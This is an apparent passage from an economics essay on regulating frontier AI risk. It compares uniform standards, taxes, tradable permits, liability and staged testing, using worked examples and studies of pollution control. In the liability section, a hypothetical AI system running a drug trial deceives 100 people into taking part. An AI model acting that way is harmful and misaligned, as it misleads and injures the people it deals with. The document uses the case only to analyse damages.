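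When marginal cost curves are straight lines, each developer's contribution to the saving from moving work is half the difference between its marginal cost under the standard and the common price, multiplied by the number of units that move to or from it. The difference is halved because the first unit moved saves all of it and the last saves nothing. Developer 1 contributes ½ × 5 × 5 = $12.5 million, developer 2 contributes ½ × 2 × 1 = $1 million, and developer 3 contributes ½ × 16 × 4 = $32 million. The total is $45.5 million, most of which comes from reducing developer 3's work.

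The proof assumes that a developer's marginal cost rises as it does more safety work. Where marginal costs don't rise, as at the cement plants that Glenk and colleagues studied, a small increase in the carbon price can make a plant jump from a modest emissions cut to a very large one. Such jumps would tend to average out across hundreds of plants, but with only a handful of frontier developers, one developer's jump could take the total well past the target. A tax slightly too low to trigger that jump could leave the total well short.

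If a developer's first unit of risk reduction costs more than the tax, it makes no reduction and pays the tax on all of its risk. Its marginal cost is then higher than everyone else's, but this is still the cheapest outcome overall, because any reduction it made would cost more than the same reduction by another developer.

### Who pays

The tax has the same resource cost as the permits but affects the developers' finances very differently. They are left with 39 units of residual risk, so at $12 million a unit they owe the government a transfer of $468 million, nearly four times what they spend on safety. The table shows what each developer pays in total, including taxes and permit trades, in millions of dollars.

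| Rule | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Developers' total | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform standard | 24.5 | 49 | 98 | 171.5 | 171.5 |
| Separate standards of 12, 6 and 3 units | 72 | 36 | 18 | 126 | 126 |
| Tax, or permits sold at auction | 168 | 204 | 222 | 594 | 126 |
| Free permits, 13 each | 12 | 48 | 66 | 126 | 126 |

The tax uses up $45.5 million less in resources than the standard, but developers could truthfully tell an official that it cost them $594 million. An evaluator who compared that figure with the $171.5 million for the standard would wrongly conclude that the tax was far more expensive.

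A textbook chapter on pollution, *Compliance Costs, Uncertainty, and Information*, has a similar example with two firms that must cut their total emissions from 140 tonnes to 84. The social cost is $14,700 under a tax, either kind of permit, or standards tailored to each firm. Under a uniform standard of 42 tonnes each, the firms' marginal costs are $270 and $950, and the social cost is $20,480. The firms would also pay $44,100 in tax under the tax policy, so both prefer free permits to a tax. The chapter suggests this may be one reason polluters increasingly support permits.

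In both examples, every firm also pays less with free permits than under the uniform standard. This is because each firm received enough permits to cover exactly what the standard would have allowed, so it could choose not to trade and be no worse off. With a different allocation, some firms could be worse off than under the standard.

Setting a separate standard for each developer also achieves the lowest total cost, but only if the regulator knows every developer's costs. Developer 1 would have to spend $72 million because it is good at reducing risk, while developer 3 would spend only $18 million. Every developer would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its costs, and a regulator that believed them would set the wrong standards.

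A subsidy of $12 million for each unit removed would also lead the developers to remove 12, 6 and 3 units. The government would pay $252 million for safety measures that cost $126 million, and the developers would keep the difference. McKitrick points out that a subsidy gives firms a different incentive to enter the industry than a tax does. If each new developer creates risk and the government pays it to remove some of that risk, total risk may grow.

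### Similar developers, similar costs

If all three developers had c = 2, the uniform standard would cost each of them $49 million, or $147 million in total. A tax of $14 million per unit would lead each to remove the same seven units at the same cost, and nobody would trade permits. When developers are identical, a uniform standard already equalises their marginal costs, so a tax or permits would not lower the total.

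For cost curves of this shape, the cost of a uniform standard divided by the lowest possible cost equals the average of c times the average of 1/c.

| Values of c | Cost of the standard compared with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | Equal |
| 1.8, 2, 2.2 | 0.7% higher |
| 1, 2, 4 | 36% higher |
| 1, 2, 10 | 131% higher |

The cost gap between a standard and a tax grows roughly with the square of the spread in developers' costs, so small differences hardly matter. If one developer's costs are 10% above the middle and another's are 10% below, choosing a tax over a standard saves almost nothing.

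Nobody has published these cost figures for frontier AI developers. The developers buy similar chips and hire from the same small pool of people, so their costs for routine testing may be close. The cost of securing model weights could differ much more, since some companies own their data centres and others rent them. Costs may also differ more between the biggest developers and the rest. The main duties in the American laws apply only to the largest developers, even if a smaller one could reduce risk by the same amount at a tenth of the cost.

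If two developers have the same cost curves but one answers to a stricter regulator, their marginal costs will differ, and the standards will again cost more in total than an equivalent tax or permit scheme.

### The cost curve depends on the rule

The rule can change a developer's cost curve, though so far we have used the same curve under every rule. McKitrick stresses that the usual curve applies only when firms can meet a limit however they like. The curve has a different shape if the rule also restricts their output or if the government covers some of the cost.

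A hypothetical developer can lower its risk by filtering answers or by limiting who can use the model. The marginal cost, in millions of dollars, is 2f for the f-th unit of risk removed by filters and 6m for the m-th unit removed by access limits. The cheapest way to remove 12 units is to remove nine with filters and three with access limits, at a total cost of $108 million and a marginal cost of $18 million. If a design standard requires the developer to remove all 12 with filters, the total cost rises to $144 million and the marginal cost to $24 million. An evaluator who measured the developer's costs under the design standard would therefore overstate what the same reduction would cost under a tax or a performance standard.

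A later encyclopedia entry, *Marginal Abatement Costs* (McKitrick, 2018), adds that an industry's curve is well defined only if the policy equalises marginal costs across all emitters. The tax does this for the three developers, so the next unit of safety costs $12 million whichever of them provides it. Under the uniform standard, the next unit costs $7 million, $14 million or $28 million depending on the developer, and $16.3 million only if they share it equally. The industry's marginal cost of safety under the standard therefore has no single value until someone specifies who will do the extra work.

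Using the cost of a uniform standard to predict the cost of a permit market can lead to a large overestimate. Burtraw and Cannon (2000), in *Heterogeneity in Costs and Second-Best Policies for Environmental Protection*, estimated the cost of cutting American emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, by 25%. They looked at coal-fired power, gas-fired power, industrial boilers and other combustion, and road transport. If each sector cut its emissions by a quarter, the last ton would cost $357 at coal plants and $3,912 in industry, and annual spending on controls would rise from $3.7 billion to $9 billion. If the sectors divided the cuts as cheaply as possible, spending would rise to only $6.4 billion. An analyst who used the $9 billion figure for a permit market would therefore predict an added cost of $5.3 billion, almost twice the $2.7 billion under the cheapest division.

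Cost curves also depend on what happens elsewhere and on what has happened before. Morris, Paltsev and Reilly (2012), in *Marginal Abatement Costs and Marginal Welfare Costs for Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, used a model of the world economy to draw curves for carbon dioxide. When other countries cut their emissions, they used less oil, so its price fell and the United States needed a higher carbon price to reach a fixed level of emissions. The curves for 2050 were lower than those for 2010, partly because of new technology and partly because of the earlier cuts. They concluded that nobody should use such curves to estimate welfare losses, because the curves did not match those losses well.

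An AI developer's cost of delaying a release depends on whether its rivals also delay. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost a developer about $200 million if it waited alone and $17 million if its rivals waited too. Most of the $200 million is a transfer to rivals.

A developer will delay a release only if the tax it avoids is at least as large as its own cost of waiting. Even if every rival were waiting, a developer could gain about $200 million by releasing on time, so the tax on two months of risk would have to be at least that high. A standard could make all of them wait at a cost of about $17 million each, leaving aside what users lose. A uniform standard for delay could therefore cost much less than the textbook comparison suggests, and a tax set at the actual harm might produce no delay. The equal marginal cost condition assumes that a developer's own cost equals the cost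 to society, which is reasonable for staff and compute but poor when developers are racing to release.

### Output when nobody pays for residual risk

The totals in the example apply only if the developers keep the same three models. Under a standard, a developer pays nothing for the risk that remains after it complies, so it has less reason than under a tax or permits to hold back a product that is still risky.

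If a second model like developer 3's first would earn $150 million before safety costs, the developer would launch it under the standard. It would have to remove seven of the model's 20 units of risk, for $98 million, and the launch would add the other 13. Under the tax, it would spend $18 million to remove three units and pay $204 million on the other 17, so it would drop the model. If $12 million is a fair estimate of the harm from one unit, dropping the model is the better outcome, because launching it under the standard would bring in $150 million but use up $98 million and do $156 million of harm.

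A standard could avoid this by limiting the developer's total risk instead of prescribing the safety work on each model. Both models would then share one limit. New developers could still add risk unless the regulator tightened everyone's limit. With a fixed number of permits, a new developer has to buy permits from another developer, which then has to remove more risk.

Standards that limit a rate can have stranger effects. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) studied low carbon fuel standards, which limit the average carbon emitted per unit of fuel energy. A company can comply by selling less petrol or by selling more ethanol, which emits less carbon per unit but still emits some. If fuel i emits b_i per unit and the limit is s, the company sells it at a price of

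p_i = MC_i + λ(b_i − s),

where MC_i is the marginal cost of producing the fuel and λ measures how tightly the limit binds. A fuel dirtier than the limit carries an implicit tax. A cleaner fuel gets an implicit subsidy, although it also does harm. Total fuel sales can therefore rise, and if they rise enough, so can total emissions. The economist Gloria Helfand had found the same possibility for limits on pollution per unit of output in *Standards versus Standards* (1991).

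In their simulations of the American fuel market, emissions were unlikely to rise and in some cases fell a great deal. The larger problem was cost. A standard that cut carbon per unit of energy by 10% cost between $307 and $2,272 per metric ton of carbon dioxide prevented, while a policy that reached the same emissions efficiently cost between $60 and $868. They add that the result applies to any rule that limits a rate when the aim is to limit a total.

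Several natural safety standards for AI limit rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Suppose a company offers a large model that gives four harmful answers per million requests and a small one that gives one per million. If the large model handles 100 million requests and the small one 50 million, together they give 450 harmful answers, an average of three per million. If a regulator limited the average to two per million, the company could comply by promoting the small model until it handled 200 million requests, with no change in use of the large one. The average would fall to two, but the number of harmful answers would rise to 600. More likely, the company would also move some users away from the large model, and the total might fall. An evaluator who looked only at the average would not know whether the total had risen or fallen.

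The form of a standard affects output and profit in other ways. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control Standards* (Helfand, 1988) models a firm with two inputs, one that adds to pollution and one that reduces it. It compares five kinds of standard, each set to lead to the same amount of pollution.

| Standard, from least output to most | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
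| Limit on output | Lower than with a limit on the polluting input |
| Limit on the polluting input | Lower than with a limit on total pollution |
| Limit on total pollution | Highest of the five |
| Limit on pollution per unit of output or input | Lower than with a limit on total pollution |
| Minimum use of the pollution-reducing input | Lower than with a limit per unit of output or input |

A direct limit leaves the firm the most freedom, so it costs the firm the least. Computing power is a polluting input in this sense, so a cap on compute belongs in the second row. The last row depends on Helfand's assumption that the pollution-reducing input also helps make the product. Testers fit that assumption when they find faults that customers would also dislike. A filter that only blocks answers doesn't fit it, so requiring filters won't necessarily raise output.

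Legislators don't always want the cheapest form of regulation. Helfand gives the example of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's smoke. Plants could have met a sulphur limit by switching to low-sulphur coal from the western United States. Politicians from the east, where coal has more sulphur, wanted to protect mining jobs and backed a rule that required scrubbers.

### What trading has saved in pollution control

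The best evidence on these savings comes from *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to set up a permit market for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. All 318 plants in the study had to install instruments that measured their emissions continuously. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the existing rules, which set the same limit on dust concentration for every plant. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest. The study ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break for a pandemic lockdown.

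To estimate the savings, the researchers used 8,433 bids to buy or sell permits. A plant's bid shows roughly what it would cost to cut its emissions a little more, so they used the bids to estimate each plant's marginal cost curve. Because plants were randomly assigned to the market or the control group, the two groups should have had similar curves. The researchers then compared the cost of keeping total emissions at the same level when plants divided those emissions as the market did and as the control group did. The market's division was 11% cheaper, counting only the variable costs of pollution control.

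Emissions at the plants in the market were also 20–30% lower than at the others, partly because the regulator's cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules and was lowered further when permits proved cheap. Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the concentration limits before the study. Simply comparing spending in the two groups would have mixed up the savings from trading with the cost of extra pollution control, so the researchers held emissions constant.

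Savings can also come from moving work between sectors regulated under different rules. In *Sacred Cars?* (2008), Fowlie, Knittel and Wolfram compared two American programmes for nitrogen oxides that took effect in 2004, one for power plants and the other for new cars and light trucks. They used engineering estimates of the cost of each available technology at 632 coal-fired generating units, and the government's engineering estimates for vehicles. The marginal cost of cutting a ton from cars was less than half that at power plants. Stricter rules for cars and looser ones for power plants could have achieved the same total reduction and saved nearly $2 billion, or 9% of the two programmes' combined cost.

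That was far more than the $94 million that an earlier study estimated for the gains from coordinating work within the American sulphur dioxide market, although the $94 million was a larger share of its programme's costs, at 17%. The result assumes that a ton of pollution does the same damage wherever it comes from. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare the marginal cost of safety at developers with the marginal cost at companies that deploy their models, or at laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA. Even if a regulator divided the work perfectly among developers, the total cost could still be too high, because these other companies and laboratories might be able to reduce the same risk more cheaply.

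*Estimating the Gains to Emission Trading* (Newell, Pizer and Shih, 2004) uses the spending that plants reported to the US Census Bureau between 1979 and 1985. The study was meant to cover paper, steel, chemicals and oil refining, but the draft has results only for sulphur dioxide at steel plants. It estimates each plant's marginal cost under the existing rules, then calculates how much the plants would have saved if trading had equalised those costs. The estimated saving was $300,000 to $800,000 per plant per year in 1982 dollars, or 5–14% of the plants' total spending on air pollution control. The preferred model's estimate was near the bottom of that range.

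These results are shaky. For 1979 to 1982, 61% of the values for pollution control were missing, and the researchers filled them in statistically. The estimated marginal costs were negative at low levels of control, which would mean that plants could have saved money by cutting emissions but chose not to. The estimated saving was between 50% and more than 100% of spending on sulphur dioxide alone, and a saving above 100% makes sense only if the negative costs are real. The researchers described the work as preliminary and had not explained the negative costs.

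Still, the paper gives a good reason to distrust the larger savings common in earlier work. Engineering studies had estimated savings of 7% to 95%, with a median of about 80%, but most compared the cheapest possible division of work with a hypothetical uniform standard. Real regulators often adjust their demands to what a plant can manage, so actual standards may waste less money than a uniform one.

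| Study | Comparison | Source of the cost estimates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstone and colleagues | Permit market and uniform concentration limits | Permit bids in a randomised trial | 11% of variable costs |
| Fowlie and colleagues | Equal marginal costs and separate rules for cars and power plants | Engineering data | 9% of both programmes' costs |
| Newell and colleagues | Sulphur dioxide trading and existing rules at steel plants | Census records | 5–14% of air pollution control costs |
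| Burtraw and Cannon | Free permits and an equal percentage cut in four sectors | Model of the whole economy | 20% of social cost |

Savings of about a tenth are therefore a more realistic starting point than the 27% in the three-developer example, and much more realistic than 80%. There is no comparable estimate for AI. The American laws don't require a uniform amount of safety work, since each developer follows its own framework, and the developers that promise the least may not be those with the highest marginal costs. The savings from moving to the cheapest division of work could therefore be larger or smaller than they would be under a uniform standard.

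### When a transfer has a cost

The example treats the $468 million in tax payments as a pure transfer, so it leaves out a loss that Burtraw and Cannon find in an economy that already taxes wages. Their model includes a 40% tax on labour income, which makes some people work less. A tax on emissions raises prices, which lowers what a wage can buy and discourages work a little more. But the government can undo much of this damage by using the revenue to cut the tax on labour.

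Free permits also raise prices, because a firm that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it and passes that cost on to its customers. The firms' owners keep the value of the permits, except for the part the government can tax. A standard raises prices by less, since firms pay nothing for the emissions that remain. In the model, lower output accounted for about 20% of the emission cuts under a tax or permits, and 5% under standards.

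For the 25% cut in nitrogen oxides, the researchers estimated the following costs to society.

| Rule | All four sectors modelled separately, $ million | Sectors averaged into one, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions tax | 2,070 | 3,504 |
| Free tradable permits | 3,254 | 5,222 |
| Performance standard | 4,092 | 4,339 |
| Technology mandate | 4,603 | 5,035 |

The tax and the permits lead to the same emissions but, unlike in the example, have different costs. For very small cuts, free permits were the most expensive rule, because nearly all emissions remained and every remaining ton raised prices. Once the cut reached about 4%, the savings from trading outweighed this disadvantage.

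For the last column, the researchers replaced the four sectors' costs with an average. This removed the savings from trading but not the permits' disadvantage, so the performance standard appeared cheaper than the permits until the cut reached 39%. Earlier economists had used averaged data and concluded that standards could beat free permits. An evaluator who used a single average cost for all AI developers could make the same error.

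The size of the effect matters when choosing between giving permits away and selling them. At about $600 a ton, the remaining permits in the model were worth roughly $7.9 billion, and using free permits instead of a tax cost society $1.2 billion more, or about 15 cents per dollar of permits. At the same rate, giving away the 39 permits in the AI example, worth $468 million, would cost about $70 million more than taxing the same risk. Trading saves only $45.5 million compared with the uniform standard, so the standard could cost less than free permits.

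This rough calculation uses a ratio from a model of the American economy in the 1990s and assumes that developers pass the price of permits on to their customers. Auctioning the permits would avoid the extra cost if the government used the money to cut taxes on work, but developers would then pay the $468 million.

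## Checking whether a tax or permit scheme would work as intended for AI

In the three-developer example, the tax and the permits saved money partly because of several assumptions that may not hold for AI. An evaluator should check whether each one holds for the proposed scheme.

| Condition | Question to ask about a proposal |
|---|---|
| The unit means the same at every developer | Do two developers with the same bill pose the same risk? |
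| The charge moves safety | Can a developer cut its bill without making anything safer? |
| Developers and the regulator agree about the risk | Whose estimate of the risk decides what a developer does? |
| The permit market has enough traders | Could one company move the price? |
| Harm adds up across developers | Does it matter which developer removes the next unit? |

### A unit that means the same at every developer

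Most proposals to charge AI developers base the charge on compute, because cloud companies already meter it. The World Economic Forum published one in February 2026, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute, and auction permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

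The multiplier has to turn a count of compute into a measure of risk, which is difficult. Suppose a permit costs $2 million, developer A trains with 100 units of compute and developer B with 50, and both have a multiplier of 1. Each could add a safeguard that removes four units of assessed hazard and lowers its multiplier to 0.8. A would save 20 permits, worth $40 million, while B would save ten, worth $20 million. A therefore has reason to pay up to $10 million per unit of hazard removed and B only $5 million, so the scheme does not equalise their marginal costs of safety. The evaluators could correct this by cutting B's multiplier to 0.6, but only if they knew that both safeguards removed four units, in which case the regulator could charge for hazard directly.

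A cap on weighted compute also doesn't hold total risk constant unless the weights are right. With 1,000 permits and an average multiplier of 1, developers can train with 1,000 units of compute. If the average multiplier falls to 0.5, they can train with 2,000. Total risk stays the same if the risk per unit has also halved, but rises by half if the risk per unit has fallen by only a quarter.

Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that regulators would have to define a high-stakes run, that developers could split their training to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private companies. He replies that bank regulators already deal with similar problems when they weight a bank's assets by risk, and that an imperfect price is better than none. Whether an imperfect price is better than none for AI depends on how developers respond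 to it.

A regulator may not know which users of compute do the most harm. Kang (2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know how people's demand for a product relates to the harm that each extra unit does, and who judges each policy by its worst case. The best policy for that regulator is a ceiling on quantity, but a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows that the heaviest users do less harm per unit than the others. With compute, the companies willing to pay the most may not be the safest.

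Several other schemes use a similar unit for a different purpose. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for the compute that companies use to run models for customers, leaving out training. They want to save energy and help smaller firms compete. In their model, a company that uses x operations loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance, where k sets how fast that loss shrinks, and pays a per operation. Its best choice is

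x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

A permit price of b per operation raises the company's cost per operation from a to a + b. If k is 1 and permits cost as much as the computing itself, the company cuts its computing use by about 29%.

That scheme would make some safety measures more expensive. The developer in the earlier example spent $50 million a year on compute for a second model that checks every answer. If permits doubled the price of compute, the checking would cost $100 million, even with free permits. The proposal also limits total use only loosely, because a company that runs more operations receives a larger free allowance. The allowance is the company's output, measured in operations, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor.

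Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The government would charge a percentage of the price at the point of sale, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. They acknowledge that tokens are not a standard unit, because the count for the same sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits the text. They propose a separate rate for each family of models, with cloud companies checking the counts. This could work well enough for their purpose, which is to replace tax revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers. It would be a poor charge on risk, because a harmless text such as a novel can use far more tokens than a dangerous one such as a recipe for a nerve agent.

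Most of the tax proposals in Washington also have other purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly's plan for a fund to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses compute taxes, token taxes and state-issued compute permits as ways to share income.

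Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. AI companies may therefore face a federal tax before a federal safety standard. The tax wouldn't be a safety measure just because it falls on AI, although its revenue could pay for inspectors.

### A charge that moves safety as well as scale

A developer can respond to a compute tax by training a smaller model, spending less on safety, or both. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) built a model to find out when a higher price for compute makes the outcome of a race between developers safer.

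Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Let X_p and X_s be the two amounts. Performance p and safety s are then

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

A developer's probability of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a loss on every developer. A and B measure how productive a developer is at safety and at performance, respectively. The other three symbols are percentages that economists call elasticities.

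| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Percentage rise in s from 1% more compute spent on safety |
| β | Percentage rise in p from 1% more compute spent on performance |
| θ | Percentage fall in s when p rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same |

A high θ means that more capable models are much harder to make safe. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ).

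If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). A higher price makes developers buy less compute, so c is below 1, and safety improves only if the exponent is negative, which requires θ > α/β.

When α and β are both 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute and the threshold is θ = 1. The table shows what happens if a developer halves both kinds of compute, starting from a 90% chance of no disaster.

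| θ | Exponent, α − θβ | Change in the odds | New chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Multiplied by 0.84 | 88.3% |
| 1 | 0 | None | 90% |
| 2 | −0.5 | Multiplied by 1.41 | 92.7% |

Developers might not cut both kinds of compute in the same proportion, so Jensen and colleagues solved the race numerically for many combinations of parameter values, with identical developers. The same threshold determined the direction of the effect each time, but they did not prove that it always does. Their developers also can't enter or leave the race, so the model doesn't cover a tax high enough to drive one out.

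If θ is low, a price on compute can therefore be worse than no price, contrary to Christoph's rule of thumb. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. A developer could get a rough idea of θ by training models of several sizes, spending the same share of compute on safety each time, and measuring how often each model causes harm in tests. If the larger models cause harm more often, θ is probably above the threshold and a compute tax would help. If they cause harm less often, the tax would make the developer's models smaller and less safe.

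The regulator could avoid the problem by exempting compute that developers spend on safety. But training to make a model safe and training to make it useful use the same chips, and often the same run, so developers would have a strong incentive to report as much of their compute as possible as safety spending. Taxing the assessed hazard avoids this incentive, provided that someone can assess the hazard.

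Risk multipliers can also cause problems because they give some developers cheaper compute than others. In the racing model, a large enough discount for one developer brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can take more care. A moderate discount often lowers overall safety, even when the favoured developer takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals, because the rivals may take fewer precautions to keep up. Christoph's discount has an advantage over those in the model, since a developer must show better safeguards to get it. Jensen and colleagues leave discounts of that kind to future work.

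### Agreement about the risk

Suppose a developer expects $500 million in profit from a release. The regulator thinks the release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and would rather stop it. The developer thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the government charges for the harm only after it occurs, the developer expects to pay $100 million and goes ahead with the release. Charging $1 billion in advance would stop the release, because the charge exceeds the expected profit.

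Charging in advance on the regulator's estimate can work when the developer only decides whether to release a product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that it fails when the developer also has to decide how much to test. In their model, a developer can offer a product to a limited number of users in one period, learn something about its harms, and then release it widely or withdraw it in the next. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it.

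Suppose the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers and reaches certainty at κ testers. If the whole market has N users, the best number of testers is

μ = (½·Λ·N/κ)²·κ,

as long as this is no more than κ. Λ is the expected later gain from the information divided by the immediate net harm from exposing one more person. With N at 100 million, κ at 10 million and Λ at 0.05, the regulator wants 625,000 testers. An optimistic developer who pays the regulator's estimate of the harm on each tester still overrates its chances of a successful release afterwards. If it expects twice the later gain, its Λ is 0.1 and it wants 2.5 million testers, four times as many.

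A regulator who knew the developer's beliefs could raise the tax to correct for this optimism. But the developer would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. If every developer faces the same rate per user, the regulator can only set it for the average developer. More optimistic developers will then test on too many people, and more pessimistic ones on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose staged testing instead. The regulator either allows full release or limits the product to a trial, of up to 625,000 people in this example, and then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large, so all of them use the full allowance whatever they believe. A tax could produce the same result only if it jumped at the limit, for example by taking all the revenue of any developer that exceeded it, which would effectively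 make it a quantity limit.

The model assumes the regulator's beliefs are correct, so an overcautious regulator's decision to hold back useful products would count as optimal. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw a product, which isn't possible once the developer has published an AI model's weights. If a release is irreversible, the trial has no value and the regulator either approves or refuses.

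Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, reach a similar rule from different assumptions. Their regulator doesn't know how a developer learns about its technology or what the developer wants. The rule that does best in the worst case sets no marginal charge up to a quantity limit, and adjusts that limit as evidence comes in.

A mandatory trial might add little cost for developers that would run one anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company voluntarily limiting a release to learn about the risks. An evaluator would include such voluntary trials in the baseline.

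### Liability as a price paid after harm

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers to charge AI developers through the courts rather than through a tax. He supports taxing carbon because it is easy to tell how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he expects that a regulator can't easily tell how much one decision at a laboratory adds to the risk, but that a court can often trace an actual injury to a particular system.

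Ordinary damages don't work for a catastrophe, because the company would go bankrupt before paying them. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

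The $2 billion covers the risk in full only if a case like this was certain to arise. If the developer had expected a one-in-ten chance of such a visible failure, its expected payment before release was $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to close the gap, and many companies could not pay that either. Weil accepts that liability works badly if such warning shots are unlikely. He also notes that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award large multiples of the ordinary damages. He wants legislatures to change these rules in advance, so that developers know what to expect.

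Liability depends on the developer's beliefs even more than a tax does, because the developer has to forecast its own lawsuits. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. The price would then depend on a cautious insurer's beliefs instead of the developer's, and a developer who could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. This works only if insurers will sell the cover, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies. If all insurers refused, the rule would no longer price risk and would instead bar any company without a very large balance sheet from deploying the model.

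Weil and Arnold (2025) say in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance is not enough without liability. An insurer has no reason to charge more for a dangerous model if nobody can make the developer pay for the damage.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The certifiers' standards would then have to secure the precautions that liability would otherwise encourage. Certification would appeal least to developers who believe their models are harmless, because they expect few lawsuits.

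Economists disagree on whether to charge before or after harm occurs. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain, and finds that in many cases liability does better than advance restrictions. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and his to their assumption that beliefs vary between developers and are private. They accept that charging after the harm works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides don't disagree much and courts can enforce damages. At least the second condition seems not to hold for frontier AI, since even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagree publicly about how large the risks are.

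### Enough traders for a permit market

The earlier result that free permits don't change who does the safety work assumed that no developer could influence the permit price. Surat's particulate market had 162 plants, whereas Irwin and colleagues name only four American companies with frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI), along with DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Bornstein and Bedi call the AI market an oligopoly, although they propose permits for it.

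The three-developer example shows how much this can matter. The regulator again issues 39 permits, and the developers must remove 21 units between them. In each row after the first, one developer chooses how many permits to sell, knowing that selling more will lower the price, while the other two take the price as given.

| Who receives the permits | Who sets the price | Price, $ million | Units removed by developers 1, 2 and 3 | Total cost, $ million |
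|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 each | Nobody | 12.0 | 12, 6, 3 | 126 |
| 13 each | Developer 1 | 14.4 | 10.2, 7.2, 3.6 | 130 |
| All to developer 3 | Developer 3 | 13.8 | 13.8, 6.9, 0.3 | 144 |
| All to developer 1 | Developer 1 | 27.0 | 0.7, 13.5, 6.8 | 274 |

With equal allocations, market power adds only 3% to the cost, because developer 1 has few permits to withhold. If developer 1 owns all the permits, it sells fewer to push up the price, which more than doubles, and uses the rest to avoid doing its own cheap safety work. The total cost is then 60% higher than the $171.5 million under the uniform standard. The loss from market power therefore depends at least as much on how the regulator allocates permits as on how few developers there are.

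This calculation leaves out the competition between developers for customers. A developer could refuse to sell permits so that a rival cannot train its next model. Companies in the same industry have more to gain from hoarding permits than companies that don't compete, such as a textile mill and a chemical plant. Letting other companies trade, such as cloud providers or firms that deploy models, would make hoarding harder, but only if the unit used for permits also measured the risk from those companies. A tax avoids the problem because a developer can pay it without anyone else's agreement.

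### Harm that adds up across developers

A tax and a permit market both treat a unit of risk as equally harmful whichever developer creates it. This is nearly correct for small, independent risks, because the combined risk is very close to their sum. If three models each have a 20-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster this month, the chance that at least one does is almost exactly 60 in a million.

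The sum of the developers' risks is a poor measure of the total risk when those risks are large. Suppose one developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and another, independently, has a 10% chance, so the chance of at least one disaster is 55%. Cutting the riskier developer's chance by ten points lowers the total by nine points, while cutting the safer one's by ten points lowers it by only five. A single price per point would give both developers the same incentive despite this difference.

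Jensen and colleagues also consider a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The overall risk is then the sum of each developer's risk multiplied by its chance of winning. If the leader has an 80% chance and its only rival has 20%, cutting the leader's risk by one unit lowers the overall risk four times as much as cutting the rival's by one unit. A tax would have to charge the leader four times the rival's rate per unit of risk, and the regulator would have to estimate each developer's chance of winning to set the rates.

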